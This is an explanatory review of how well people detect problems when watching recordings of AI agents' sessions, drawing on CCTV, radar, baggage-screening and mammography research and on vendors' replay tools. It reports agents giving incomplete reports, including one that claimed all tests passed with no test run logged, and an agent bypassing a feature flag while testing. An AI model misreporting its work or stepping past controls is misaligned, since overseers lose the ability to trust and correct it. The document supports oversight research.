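# What CCTV and video-review research says about watching recordings of AI agents

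## Agent session recordings and how detection is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, often without a person approving each one. Some agents work through a screen, mouse and keyboard, and their operators can save a video of what appeared on that screen. People who worry about what agents do unsupervised often propose that someone watch those videos. Most of the evidence on how much this achieves comes from studies of CCTV operators, police officers and lawyers who review body-camera footage, dashcam reviewers, and content moderators. Studies of people reviewing agents' work are recent.

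A computer-use agent works through the screen as a person would. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast such agents work, describes the process. A person gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language. The agent receives a screenshot of the desktop and responds with an action, such as a double click at certain coordinates, a drag, typed text, or a key combination. The software carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and this repeats until the agent stops or reaches the task limit. These agents are attractive because they can work with more software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, explains that an agent that can click can use old or proprietary programs for which nobody has built a special connection.

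### What a session recording contains

A session recording is a video or a series of timed screenshots of an agent's screen during one task. It is often accompanied by a trace, a written record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats traces as the usual material for human oversight. Vendors differ a good deal in what they keep.

Microsoft's "session replay" for computer-use agents is a series of screenshots with navigation buttons. Alongside it, Microsoft shows the type, coordinates and time of each action, the websites and applications the agent opened, and the credentials it used. An administrator can turn off the screenshots, and Microsoft keeps these logs for seven days by default. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, combines the screenshots from a session into a video and adds a transcript and a report.

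Cloudflare, which runs web infrastructure, records browser sessions by saving the structure of each web page and the events on it rather than pixels. A player redraws the page afterwards. In the replay, some graphics appear as blank boxes, content embedded from other sites is missing, and whatever the agent typed into a form is masked by default. Someone checking whether an agent had pasted a customer's card number into the wrong field could therefore miss the mistake, however closely they watched.

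Some agent actions never appear on screen. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026) describes a way for agents to operate applications through direct software calls instead of clicks, with better accuracy and lower cost. An agent that updates a record this way may leave the screen unchanged. The evidence is then in the log of tool calls, which AWS keeps separately, so a viewer who has only the video will miss the action.

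People watch recordings of agent sessions for different reasons. The user who set the task mostly wants to know whether the agent finished it, while a developer may be looking for a fault that recurs across many sessions, and an oversight team for rule breaches. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three similar kinds of human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person can halt or override a single output. In systemic oversight, developers study behaviour over time and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces regulations and contracts. They also stress that oversight does not arise incidentally, so an organisation has to assign it to someone.

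Permissions further limit who can review a session. Cursor's *Capabilities*, documentation from the maker of an AI code editor, describes a diagnostics tool that lets ordinary team members fetch only their own agents' transcripts, while administrators can fetch the whole team's transcripts for code they already have access to. If no administrator looks, only the person who asked for the work can review the transcript through this tool.

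### Demonstration clips made by the agent

In February 2026 Cursor gave its cloud agents, which run on remote machines, the ability to use a desktop and record themselves doing so. The agent attaches videos, screenshots and logs to its pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a person reviews before merging. In *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*, Cursor promised a video walkthrough of each finished feature "so you can review in seconds". Nelle and Robbins wrote in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that autonomous cloud agents by then created more than 30% of the pull requests the company merged.

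A clip of this kind differs from a session recording because it shows only what the agent chooses to demonstrate. In one example from Nelle and Robbins, an agent added links to source code on a marketplace page, then filmed itself clicking through the components to check the links. To test the page locally, it had temporarily bypassed the feature flag (a switch in the code) that controlled access to the page, and it restored the flag before submitting its work. There is no sign that this did any harm, and Cursor disclosed it. But a clip of working links could look the same if the agent had forgotten to restore the flag. In another example, an agent spent 45 minutes testing Cursor's documentation site, and a person can take in only a small part of that within seconds.

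Editing removes more of the session. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings*, the documentation for another coding product, states that the finished video "is not raw screen capture". The agent starts and stops the recording. Software then cuts the stretches in which the agent was planning or waiting, labels clicks and key presses, and replaces typed text with the word "typing". Recording ends at ten minutes or one gibibyte. If someone cancels the conversation during recording, Warp discards the video, which is a problem for oversight because people are presumably most likely to cancel when something looks wrong.

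A user on Cursor's forum asked whether the agent analyses its own video and corrects itself, or only presents a demo. Deschryver (2026), in *Let your AI agent capture its changes with the Playwright CLI*, describes a project where the agent inspects its captures before presenting them to the developer. This probably improves the software, but it also means the agent has vetted the evidence before a person sees any of it.

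A clip can still be the best evidence for a narrow question. If the question is whether pressing a certain key moves the cursor to the right place, ten seconds of video will answer it faster than any log. Problems arise when the clip replaces the log. Google (2025) introduced its Antigravity coding platform under the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", on the grounds that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. That is true, but those calls are also where a reviewer would find the bypassed flag.

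What an agent leaves out of its account of its own work is easier to measure in text than in video. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of what the agents had executed in 5,115 real sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is inevitable, as the two researchers point out, because a complete report would be as long as the log. It is more worrying for a reviewer that thin reports were a weak warning sign. The share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained no test run.

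The 9.4% figure comes from written reports by coding agents, most of them from a single product, so it should not be applied to video. But the agent makes the clip just as it writes the report, while the surrounding software writes the log whether or not it reflects well on the agent.

### Live monitoring, retrospective review and three limits

Live monitoring means watching events as they happen. Retrospective review means watching or searching a recording afterwards, which lets the viewer control the pace and order. One product can support both. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes a live view, where a person can watch an agent's browser and take control of it, and a replay page with a timeline, where the viewer can click any page visit or action to jump to that moment.

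Only a live viewer can stop an action before it finishes. But live viewers see everything just once, at the agent's speed, and have to stay attentive through long stretches in which nothing happens. Detection tends to get worse as the watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Someone reviewing the recording later can pause, rewind and skip, but the harm may already have happened. The recording also has to still exist, and Microsoft's default setting keeps it for only a week.

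In both situations, watching can fail at three points. Suppose an agent asked to file invoices opens a payroll spreadsheet for two seconds along the way. The viewer may be looking at another part of the screen and not notice. The viewer may also notice the spreadsheet but mistake it for a normal part of the job. Or nobody may play the recording at all, which is a problem of coverage, the share of all recorded time or sessions that a person reviews. These failures need different remedies. A larger picture may help a viewer notice the spreadsheet, but a viewer who doesn't know that payroll is off limits needs a better briefing, and neither remedy helps if nobody opens the recording.

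People's own sense of having checked is a poor guide to what they detected. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with agents, distinguishes perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check it, such as reading code or running tests) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with a planted defect). Playing a recording to the end counts as behavioural oversight, but its effectiveness has to be measured separately.

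### Signal detection: a worked example

Suppose a reviewer watches 200 session recordings. Ten are bad, meaning the agent did something it should not have, and 190 are good. The reviewer flags 8 of the bad sessions and 19 of the good ones.

The detection rate, the share of bad sessions that the reviewer flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions that the reviewer flags, is 19 out of 190, or 10%. Even with these rates, only 8 of the reviewer's 27 flags, about 30%, are right, because harmless sessions are so much more common that 10% of them outnumber the bad sessions caught. The prevalence, the share of all sessions that are bad, is 5% here. If it were 0.5%, with 10 bad sessions among 2,000, the same two rates would produce 8 correct flags and 199 wrong ones, and only about 4% of flags would be right.

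The percentage of correct decisions is not a useful measure here. This reviewer decides 179 of the 200 sessions correctly, or 89.5%, but a reviewer who flagged nothing would score 95%.

Signal detection theory deals with this by measuring a viewer's ability to tell bad from good separately from their readiness to report. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the idea to nineteenth-century experiments on lifting weights, in which the same weight felt slightly heavier on one lift than on another. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI and need to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

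Under the theory, each recorded session leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Bad sessions arouse more on average, but suspicion varies within both kinds, and some good sessions look worse than some bad ones. In the simplest version, the suspicion levels for good and bad sessions form two bell curves of equal width. The reviewer flags every session whose suspicion level exceeds the reviewer's cut-off, called the decision criterion.

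Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The two rates are enough to calculate it:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If the good sessions are centred at zero, the criterion must lie 1.28 standard deviations above zero for 10% of them to exceed it. For 80% of the bad sessions to exceed it, their centre must lie 0.84 standard deviations above the criterion. So d' = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, or about 2.1. A d' of zero would mean that the reviewer could not tell bad sessions from good ones.

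Suppose a manager complains about wasted investigations, and the reviewer becomes stricter, raising the criterion from 1.28 to 1.87. The curves don't move, but now only about 3% of good sessions and 60% of bad ones exceed the criterion. A more lenient reviewer lowers the criterion.

| Criterion | Bad sessions flagged (of 10) | Good sessions flagged (of 190) | Flags that are right | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
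| Lenient | 9 (90%) | 38 (20%) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 2.1 |
| Original | 8 (80%) | 19 (10%) | 8 of 27 (30%) | 2.1 |
| Strict | 6 (60%) | 6 (3%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 2.1 |

The strict reviewer wastes far less of other people's time than the original reviewer but misses four bad sessions instead of two. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a miss does and how much work an investigation takes, and d' measures neither. Wixted notes that instructions, incentives and pressure for speed can all shift the criterion. So if a new training course raises detection from 80% to 90%, the viewers may be seeing more or only reporting more, and the false alarm rate is needed to distinguish the two. Because d' describes only the recordings that someone watched, a reviewer with an excellent d' can still miss nearly everything by watching too few of them.

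Measuring d' requires sessions with and without a target, and someone has to know which are which. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people only on targets, because a person who flags everything would then get a perfect score. *Looks Fine to Me* avoids this by giving each participant tasks without a defect as well as tasks with a silent or blatant one.

The other difficulty is small numbers, which is probably the harder one for a real review team because it may have few known bad sessions to test people on. A reviewer who catches all 10 has a detection rate of 100%, for which z has no finite value. The standard fix is to subtract half a case and use 9.5 out of 10, which gives a d' of about 2.9 in this example. The original result of 8 out of 10 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate of about 44% to 97%. With the false alarm rate held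 at 10%, that puts d' between 1.1 and 3.2.

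## How detection changes with time spent watching

The reviewer in the worked example had the same d' for all 200 recordings. Psychologists have doubted since the Second World War that people detect targets as well at the end of a long session as at the start. In laboratory tasks, where a machine controls how long each target stays visible, people do get worse, often within half an hour. The evidence of a decline is much weaker for professionals who set their own pace, and in the largest study of them, overall accuracy improved.

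### Radar and the clock test

British observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay watched radar displays for small blips of light. The longer a watch went on, the more blips they missed, even though they had good reason to stay alert. *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 literature review for Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describes how the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find the cause. He built a simplified radar display called the clock test, in which a black pointer moved 0.3 inches every second around a dial with no numbers or marks. Occasionally the pointer jumped 0.6 inches. People watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw one of these double jumps.

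Detections fell sharply between the first and second half-hours, then more slowly. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) puts the drop at 10% in the first 30 minutes, which is smaller than people might expect from the experiment's reputation. According to See, performance in later laboratory studies typically levels off after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline happens in the first 15. A person two hours into such a task is therefore usually not much worse than a person 40 minutes in.

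Mackworth also found that short breaks restored performance, as did a small dose of amphetamine, according to *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015). Having to listen for a telephone call while watching made performance worse.

Most later laboratory tasks copied the clock test's main features. The watch lasts at least half an hour without interruption. Targets are rare, faint and come without warning, though anyone told to look at the right moment can see them. Nothing the observer does affects when the next target appears. Someone watching an agent live faces much the same conditions, except that an agent's mistakes are seldom as simple as a double jump.

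Experiments with more realistic material have mostly found the same decline. Head and Helton showed people forest and city scenes in 2012, and detections fell while responses slowed. Van Leeuwen and colleagues put 30 ships' officers in a realistic bridge simulator for eight days, with four hours on duty and eight off. The officers reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end of every watch than at the start. After reviewing this work, See concluded that realistic displays had not produced results significantly different from the older findings.

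The job most like monitoring AI agents is probably that of a security analyst who watches a screen of software alerts. Guidetti and colleagues found only three experimental tasks designed to imitate that job, all belonging to the US Air Force. In the earliest, by McIntire and colleagues, 20 military and civilian participants memorised three suspicious combinations of network address and port, and pressed a button when one appeared. They also watched a live graph for traffic above a red line. Performance declined over the 40-minute trials. But the task left out most of the skills the real job requires, and it was much shorter than a real shift. Guidetti and colleagues remark that 40 minutes of it may have been a welcome rest for active-duty analysts, who work about ten and a half hours a day with very few breaks.

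### Overload and underload

Psychologists disagree about why people detect less the longer they watch. According to the overload account, watching for a rare target uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain restores it, so less is left as the watch goes on. The underload account is that the task is too dull to hold anyone's attention, and people start responding mindlessly or thinking about something else.

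Grier and colleagues (2003) tested the underload account by trying to make people mindless. They compared the usual task, in which people press a button when they see a target, with one in which people pressed for every ordinary event and held back for a target, so that pressing became routine. Detection declined in both tasks, and people found them equally demanding and stressful. The researchers concluded that such watching takes effort throughout.

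This favours overload, and See judges that resource theory has the broadest support. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because fighting boredom is also hard work. Guidetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Bodala and colleagues in which people sustained attention better when the material was more challenging, which a simple overload account doesn't easily explain. See counts about a dozen major theories and finds none completely satisfactory. The choice of theory matters when designing a review job, because overload suggests making the work lighter and underload suggests making it more varied.

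Researchers agree more on what makes the decline worse. In 1995 See and three colleagues pooled 42 experiments. According to Speed and colleagues' summary, d' generally fell more when events (harmless ones as well as targets) arrived quickly, and when people had to compare each event with a standard they remembered rather than one in front of them.

Reviewers may have to remember which applications an agent may not open. Putting a list of those applications next to the video would be easy and might help, because reviewers could then compare the two directly instead of relying on memory. The agent's speed may be less of a problem than the general rule suggests. Most of what appears on an agent's screen is text, and when people compared letters and numbers with something in memory, a faster rate slightly reduced the decline in detection.

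Speed and colleagues note that in laboratory tasks, sensitivity (d') tends to fall as time passes, and people also become more likely to answer "no target". Part of any drop in the detection rate may therefore come from a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

### CCTV operators on a 90-minute video

*Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) reports the most relevant CCTV experiment, in which 42 full-time CCTV operators watched a 90-minute video for four kinds of target behaviour. An earlier paper that See describes appears to cover the same experiment. The footage showed work in diamond-processing plants, and the targets included picking up a small object or kicking one to another place.

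The operators as a group showed no vigilance decrement. The researchers then added 31 novices and divided the operators into generalists and specialists by the kind of surveillance they did at work. Novices and generalists got worse over time, while specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved.

Everyone watched the same video, so changes in the difficulty of the footage cannot alone explain why the groups' detection rates moved in opposite directions. Experience may explain it, but people were not randomly assigned to become specialists, and employers may give that work to people who were already good at it. The groups were also small, with 42 operators divided among them. The specialists' late rise in detections might also reflect a greater willingness to report events on weaker evidence.

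The low average detection rate is more worrying than the decline over time. The 73 viewers detected, on average, half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms, even though they knew there would be targets and had instructions about what to look for. Even if a review team could prevent the decline, 50% would be a poor detection rate for a task like this.

Donald and Donald (2014), in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, looked at how the same numbers of operators and novices behaved during the 90 minutes. Most alternated between watching and visibly disengaging. Almost a quarter disengaged in the first half-hour, and a third never did. People who disengaged detected less. See reports that in the earlier analysis of operators alone, about 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third.

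Those figures look more like people repeatedly losing and regaining focus than gradually tiring. Donald and Donald interpret the pauses as people trying to manage limited attention, which seems plausible, although someone who is bad at the task might also give up on it more often. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of attention, since a person can look at a screen while thinking about something else.

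In *An Eye Tracking Study on Vigilance Decrements in Closed Circuit Television Monitors*, Azar and Al-Qaisi had 18 students at the American University of Beirut watch four video feeds for suspicious events, such as someone taking another person's belongings. Over time, the students tended to look at each spot for less time and move their eyes farther between spots. They may have been taking in less at each spot, or they may have learned the scenes and needed less time. The study had only 18 students and found a general trend, so it is better evidence that scanning changes than that the change worsens detection.

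Operators in real control rooms probably pay less attention than the participants in these experiments. Donald's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, cites several field studies in which operators often did other things that took their attention from the displays. Neil writes that operators in tests by the UK Home Office's scientific branch knew they were being tested and so probably concentrated harder than usual.

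### The 20-minute figure

Security companies describe a sharper decline, with an operator's attention falling below acceptable levels after 20 minutes. SecuriGroup's *Understanding The Challenges of CCTV Monitoring* recommends shifts of around 20 minutes for intensive monitoring. Computer scientists use the same idea to argue for automation. *A Novice Guide towards Human Motion Analysis and Understanding* (2015) states the 20-minute figure as fact, while *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) refers only to a "relatively short period".

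The wording goes back to a school-security guide that Mary Green of Sandia wrote in 1999 for the US National Institute of Justice. She advised schools against paying staff to watch monitors in the hope of stopping incidents. She wrote that Sandia had run experiments for the Department of Energy 20 years earlier, in which people watched monitors for particular events for several hours a day. After 20 minutes, most people's attention had "degenerated to well below acceptable levels".

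The guide gives no other data. Green cited no source for the experiments and did not report detection rates, the number of participants, or what level would have been acceptable. A department that guards nuclear material presumably set it high. She also thought it reasonable for staff to watch the car park at noon if thieves often break into cars then, an exception that people rarely repeat.

*The Human Ceiling*, a white paper by Russell for Ambient AI, which sells camera software, is one of the more careful accounts of the 20-minute claim. Russell traces the wording to Green's guide and to a 2002 statement by the US government's audit office that repeats it almost word for word. He rejects a more precise version, "45% after 12 minutes" and "95% after 22 minutes", because nobody can trace its source. But the white paper then plots a smooth curve of falling performance, labelled in a caption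 as illustrative. Ambient AI's web page promoting the paper, also titled *The Human Ceiling*, credits the 20-minute threshold partly to Mackworth, whose clock test measured missed double jumps and set no threshold for acceptable performance.

In *How Many Camera Views Can Be Effectively Monitored?*, a discussion on IPVM's trade forum, one person complains that others repeat the 20-minute limit as a fact without knowing the original study. Another says that attention drops by 50% every 20 minutes, which would leave an operator with an eighth of their initial attention after an hour. Donald calls a 15-minute version of the limit anecdotal and says nobody has linked it to detection.

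Much of the decline in a laboratory task has already happened by about 20 minutes, but that figure doesn't measure how large the decline is. It is also hard to reconcile with the results for Donald, Donald and Thatcher's operators, who as a group showed no decline in 90 minutes. Twenty-minute shifts for reviewers may be sensible, but the experiments that supposedly justify the number are not available to check.

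### Mammograms and self-paced reading

The strongest evidence that detection doesn't always decline with time spent watching comes from breast screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 360 experts' readings of mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. The experts were making ordinary working decisions about real patients, and chose how long to spend on each woman's images and when to take a break. Biopsies showed which of the women recalled for further tests had cancer, and later records showed which of the others developed symptoms of cancer within three years.

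Researchers counted how many cancer-screening cases an expert had read since last pausing for at least 20 minutes. They tracked performance up to the 200th case, which took most experts more than two hours to reach. The share of cancers detected did not change significantly, but the share of women recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Average reading time also fell, from 74 seconds per case to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to about 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

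For half the women in the trial, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, so one expert's early cases were the other's late ones. Recalls and reading times fell during the session for both experts, so easier cases at the end are unlikely to explain the pattern. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions of a given minimum length, which makes it unlikely that the long sessions simply came from faster and stricter experts.

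In signal detection terms, d' stayed roughly constant while the criterion became stricter. A stricter criterion should reduce detections, as it did for the strict reviewer in the worked example. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts began so leniently that the women they later stopped recalling had only minimal signs of cancer. If so, any drop in detections might be too small to see.

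Detection may have declined slightly. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The result is consistent with either no decline or a moderate one.

With this calculation, a Norwegian study contradicts the English results less than it first seems to. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the study as covering 610,104 women and 148 radiologists. Over the first 100 cases, correct detections of cancer fell by 0.2 per thousand women, or about 5%, and false recalls fell by 10 per thousand, or 19%. The English estimate for detections over 100 cases is a fall of about 4%. The studies differ mainly in whether the fall in detections was statistically significant.

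The Norwegian researchers could not count the cancers that radiologists missed. They also had no batches read in reverse order, so they could not rule out differences between early and late cases. They estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in correct detections. English experts took longer over each case, which may have left them more room to speed up safely.

In both studies, people became quicker and less inclined to raise an alarm as they kept watching. A screening programme benefits considerably from fewer false recalls, but a team looking for one dangerous agent session in thousands might prefer extra false alarms to a missed session. Cancer is also uncommon among screened women, and low prevalence itself affects what people report.

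### Other studies of people at work

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues searched the medical database Medline and found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, only four of which had tested it in real work. One was the Norwegian study, and another was a brief wartime report on radar operators. It found that their performance declined after 30 minutes when they searched for submarines and after 45 minutes when they searched for aircraft, but it didn't give the number of operators.

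In the third study, researchers added simulated aircraft to the live displays of 16 radar operators and found no decline in detection over time. See describes what is evidently the same experiment, at the North American air defence command, and adds that detection did decline among operators on the midnight-to-7 a.m. shift. Fatigue from working at night explains this more simply than the length of the watch alone.

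In the fourth study, one group of airport X-ray screeners checked baggage for the usual 20 minutes, while another could choose when to stop, up to an hour. The software added images of weapons to the scans of real bags, as airports do routinely. Both groups detected the same share of these weapons, but only 22 screeners took part, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Detection also showed some sign of declining when bags arrived quickly, which suggests that screeners with a long queue have less control over their pace than the procedure officially allows.

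Airports still have strict rules on shift length. European rules limit continuous viewing to 20 to 30 minutes, and US screeners work for 30 minutes at a time. The responsible US agency asked Speed and colleagues to examine its limit, but they could not establish where it came from. They write that people usually cite the vigilance literature, but that a screener can stop or reverse the belt, and the bag stays in view until the screener decides. In that 1995 pool of experiments, by contrast, no target stayed on display for longer than a second and a half.

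Speed and colleagues then tested 187 screeners at six US airports, each for two hours without a break. Their presentation describes the design and the data but doesn't give results over time. The screeners worked at their own pace, and the number of bags each examined ranged from 85 to 1,000. Reviewers assigned the same two hours can therefore get through very different amounts of work.

Studies of inspectors in other jobs have found mixed results. People searching for weeds from the air got worse over several hours, while people testing aircraft for cracks at their own pace did not get better or worse over four hours. Speed and colleagues also mention an older observation that inspectors often look continuously for only 5 to 15 minutes before another part of the job interrupts them. A long shift may therefore contain very little continuous watching, which helps explain the mixed results.

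### Pace, expertise and stakes when reviewing agents

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer several reasons why mammography differs from radar. The expert readers control the pace and care about the patients, and the cancer stays on the image. They also get a lot of practice, since the English programme requires each reader to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. No study has separated these explanations, but some other evidence helps to rank them.

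High stakes alone are not enough to prevent a decline in detection, since the wartime radar observers were looking for enemy submarines and still detected less over time. There is more evidence that control over the pace helps, because the clearest declines occur when the target disappears on its own. Expertise may help even without that control. The specialists in Donald, Donald and Thatcher's study could not choose what appeared on the video or when, but their detection did not decline.

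Someone watching an agent live has the same problem as a radar observer. Someone watching a recording can control the pace, but the video keeps playing until they stop it, and a viewer who wasn't paying attention when the agent did something wrong has no reason to stop it.

Reviewing a series of still screenshots is closer to reading a mammogram than to watching continuous video. Microsoft's session replay, for example, shows each screenshot until the reviewer moves to the next. A momentary lapse therefore probably matters less than it does with continuous video, although nobody appears to have compared the two formats for agent sessions. The advantage would shrink if a manager expected so many sessions an hour that reviewers clicked through as fast as they could.

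Agent reviewers are less likely to have the mammography readers' expertise. The user who set the task knows what the agent was supposed to do, but may have little practice at noticing what it should not have done. A specialist reviewer could get that practice if someone told them what they missed. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008), advising the Home Office on how to review recorded CCTV, recommend exercises in which trainees can miss targets and receive feedback when they do. Training agent reviewers this way requires a set of recorded sessions whose faults the trainer already knows.

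A contractor reviewing hundreds of strangers' sessions may have much less reason to care than a person checking an agent's work on their own bank account, especially if nobody tells the contractor whether a flag mattered.

Rest breaks are the usual remedy, and most, but not all, laboratory experiments support them. The evidence for any particular schedule is weaker. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, reviewed about 40 publications and recommended frequent breaks, but only in line with ordinary advice for screen work. Baggage screeners reported feeling more engaged if they could choose when to stop. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting mammography experts read up to 200 cases without a break if they wish, but warn against assuming that the result applies to other jobs.

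Breaks may also change how many sessions a reviewer flags. Mammography experts recalled about 5% of women for more tests at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, and both rates fell as they continued. If agent reviewers behave the same way, the same session will be more likely to be flagged at nine in the morning than just before lunch. A team can check for this by recording the time of each verdict and giving sessions to reviewers in random order.

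Agents can run at any hour, so somebody may have to watch them live at night. The air defence operators performed steadily during the day but got worse after midnight. Unless an action is dangerous enough to need a person ready to stop it, it is probably better for a rested reviewer to watch the recording in the morning than for a tired one to watch live.

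## How many screens one person can watch

A company that runs dozens of agents at once is unlikely to pay a separate person to watch each one live. Putting one person in front of a grid of screens, as CCTV control rooms have done for decades, would be cheaper. Control-room guidelines commonly allow one operator up to 16 pictures. Little evidence supports that number, and in the best-known experiment, people watching 16 pictures missed more than a third of the events.

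### Detection with 4, 9 and 16 pictures

In 1973 Tickner and Poulton asked people to watch several prison camera feeds at once for suspicious events, and varied the number of monitors. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013) report in *Looking for trouble* that people detected events with 83% accuracy on 4 monitors, 84% on 9 and 64% on 16. Accuracy was about the same with 4 and 9 monitors, but fell by 20 percentage points between 9 and 16.

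Tickner and Poulton's title describes synthetic pictures with "a great deal of movement", so people might be able to watch more screens of quieter footage before detection drops. Stainer and colleagues quote no false alarm rates, so some of the drop at 16 screens could reflect a stricter criterion for reporting a detection.

Wallace and colleagues found in 1997 that people detected fewer targets as the number of town-centre scenes on the display increased. When Wallace and Diffley interviewed CCTV operators a year later, half said they felt comfortable with up to four screens, and 82% were confident with no more than 16. These figures are the opinions of people who do the job every day, not measurements of their performance.

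### The gap between looks

A viewer can see a whole grid of screens but examines roughly one at a time. *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, a study of CCTV operators and novices, cites eye-tracking work in which people tended to look near the centre of each screen, as if each were a separate picture. Adding a feed therefore lengthens the time before the viewer returns to each one.

Pikaar (2015), in *Human Factors Guidelines for the design of CCTV-systems*, reports that CCTV operators look at a picture for one to two seconds on average, and rates the evidence for this as low to moderate. Suppose a viewer looks at n pictures in a fixed order, for two seconds each, with no time lost in between. A full round then takes 2n seconds. If an event lasts L seconds and starts at a random moment, the chance that the viewer looks at the right picture during any part of it is (L + 2) / (2n),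 capped at 100%.

| Pictures | Seconds each goes unwatched | 2-second event | 10-second event | 30-second event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 16 | 22% | 67% | 100% |
| 16 | 30 | 13% | 38% | 100% |

If an agent opens a payroll spreadsheet for two seconds, a viewer with four screens has an even chance of looking at the right one in time. With 16 screens the chance is one in eight, and the viewer may be looking for only a fraction of a second of the event. If the event stays visible for half a minute, the viewer will look at the right screen in time with either number of screens. So the number of screens a person can cover depends heavily on how long the events last. Pikaar recommends a similar check when designing a control room, comparing the time a target stays visible with the time an operator needs to look at everything and deal with whatever turns up.

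Event length could also produce the odd pattern in Tickner and Poulton's results. Under the same assumptions, a 20-second event always gets a look with 4 or 9 pictures but only 69% of the time with 16. The 20-second duration was chosen to fit the results, so the calculation shows only that detection could stay steady and then drop suddenly as pictures are added. It also assumes that viewers recognise every event they look at, which they evidently did not always do even with four monitors.

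Unlike this imaginary viewer, real viewers can notice movement at the edge of their vision. Pikaar advises against displays that cycle automatically through cameras, partly because the constant switching makes such movement harder to detect. But real viewers also stop scanning to deal with incidents. Schreibers and colleagues describe a control room studied by Dubbeld, where operators who had just reported an incident to the police turned straight to other cameras, because waiting for officers to arrive would have left those views unattended for too long.

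### Why more pictures are harder

Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2017), in *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, studied what makes a grid difficult. They showed 15 students one, four or nine city photographs at a time. One photograph alternated between two versions that differed by a single item, such as a van or a chimney, with a brief blank screen between them. Within four and a half minutes, students found about 99% of the changes with one photograph, 92% with four and 73% with nine.

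In further experiments, enlarging a photograph made no difference to detection, and neither did cutting it into four pieces and moving them apart. Showing only the quarter that contained the change raised detection from about 92% to 100%. The difficulty seems to have come from the amount of visual material rather than the number of windows. If so, an operator gains little from merging four busy pictures into one large one.

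Students found every change when a grey rectangle showed them in advance which photograph would change, and they were as quick with nine photographs as with one. The importance of the missing object also affected speed. Students found a prominent object that disappeared from one of nine photographs faster than a marginal one that disappeared from one of four.

The blank screen in these experiments hid the movement that would normally draw a person's eye, so the task was harder than most CCTV monitoring. It may be more like watching a computer screen, where one whole page often replaces another at once.

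### How operators choose where to look

Stainer and colleagues (2013) studied two operators in the Tayside Police control room in Dundee. The room received about 100 camera feeds and showed them on a wall of 47 monitors. Each operator also had a spot monitor, a separate screen for viewing one chosen camera. The researchers recorded the operators' eye movements for 15 minutes in each of three shifts.

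Both operators spent more than 90% of their viewing time on the spot monitor, and one never looked at the wall during the morning and night sessions. While using the spot monitor, one operator switched cameras about every 27 seconds and the other about every 62 seconds. Their occasional scans of the wall lasted roughly one to four seconds.

At those speeds, one operator would need 45 minutes to go through all 100 cameras, and the other an hour and three-quarters. They seem to have looked where they expected trouble. Some cameras facing nightclubs got no attention in the morning or afternoon but a large share at night. This is only 90 minutes of observation of two people, and the researchers did not measure what the operators missed.

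An operator with 100 cameras has to choose where to look, and can choose badly. *See no evil*, a review by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues of the mental demands of surveillance, says that operators choose partly by recent experience and personal bias. An operator may follow a young man in a hooded sweatshirt while something more serious happens on another screen. In a separate experiment by Hodgetts and colleagues, cited in *Searching in CCTV*, people missed more events when they favoured some scenes than when they watched all scenes equally. Selective watching probably works better for someone who knows the streets than for a laboratory participant who is new to the scenes.

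### Display layout

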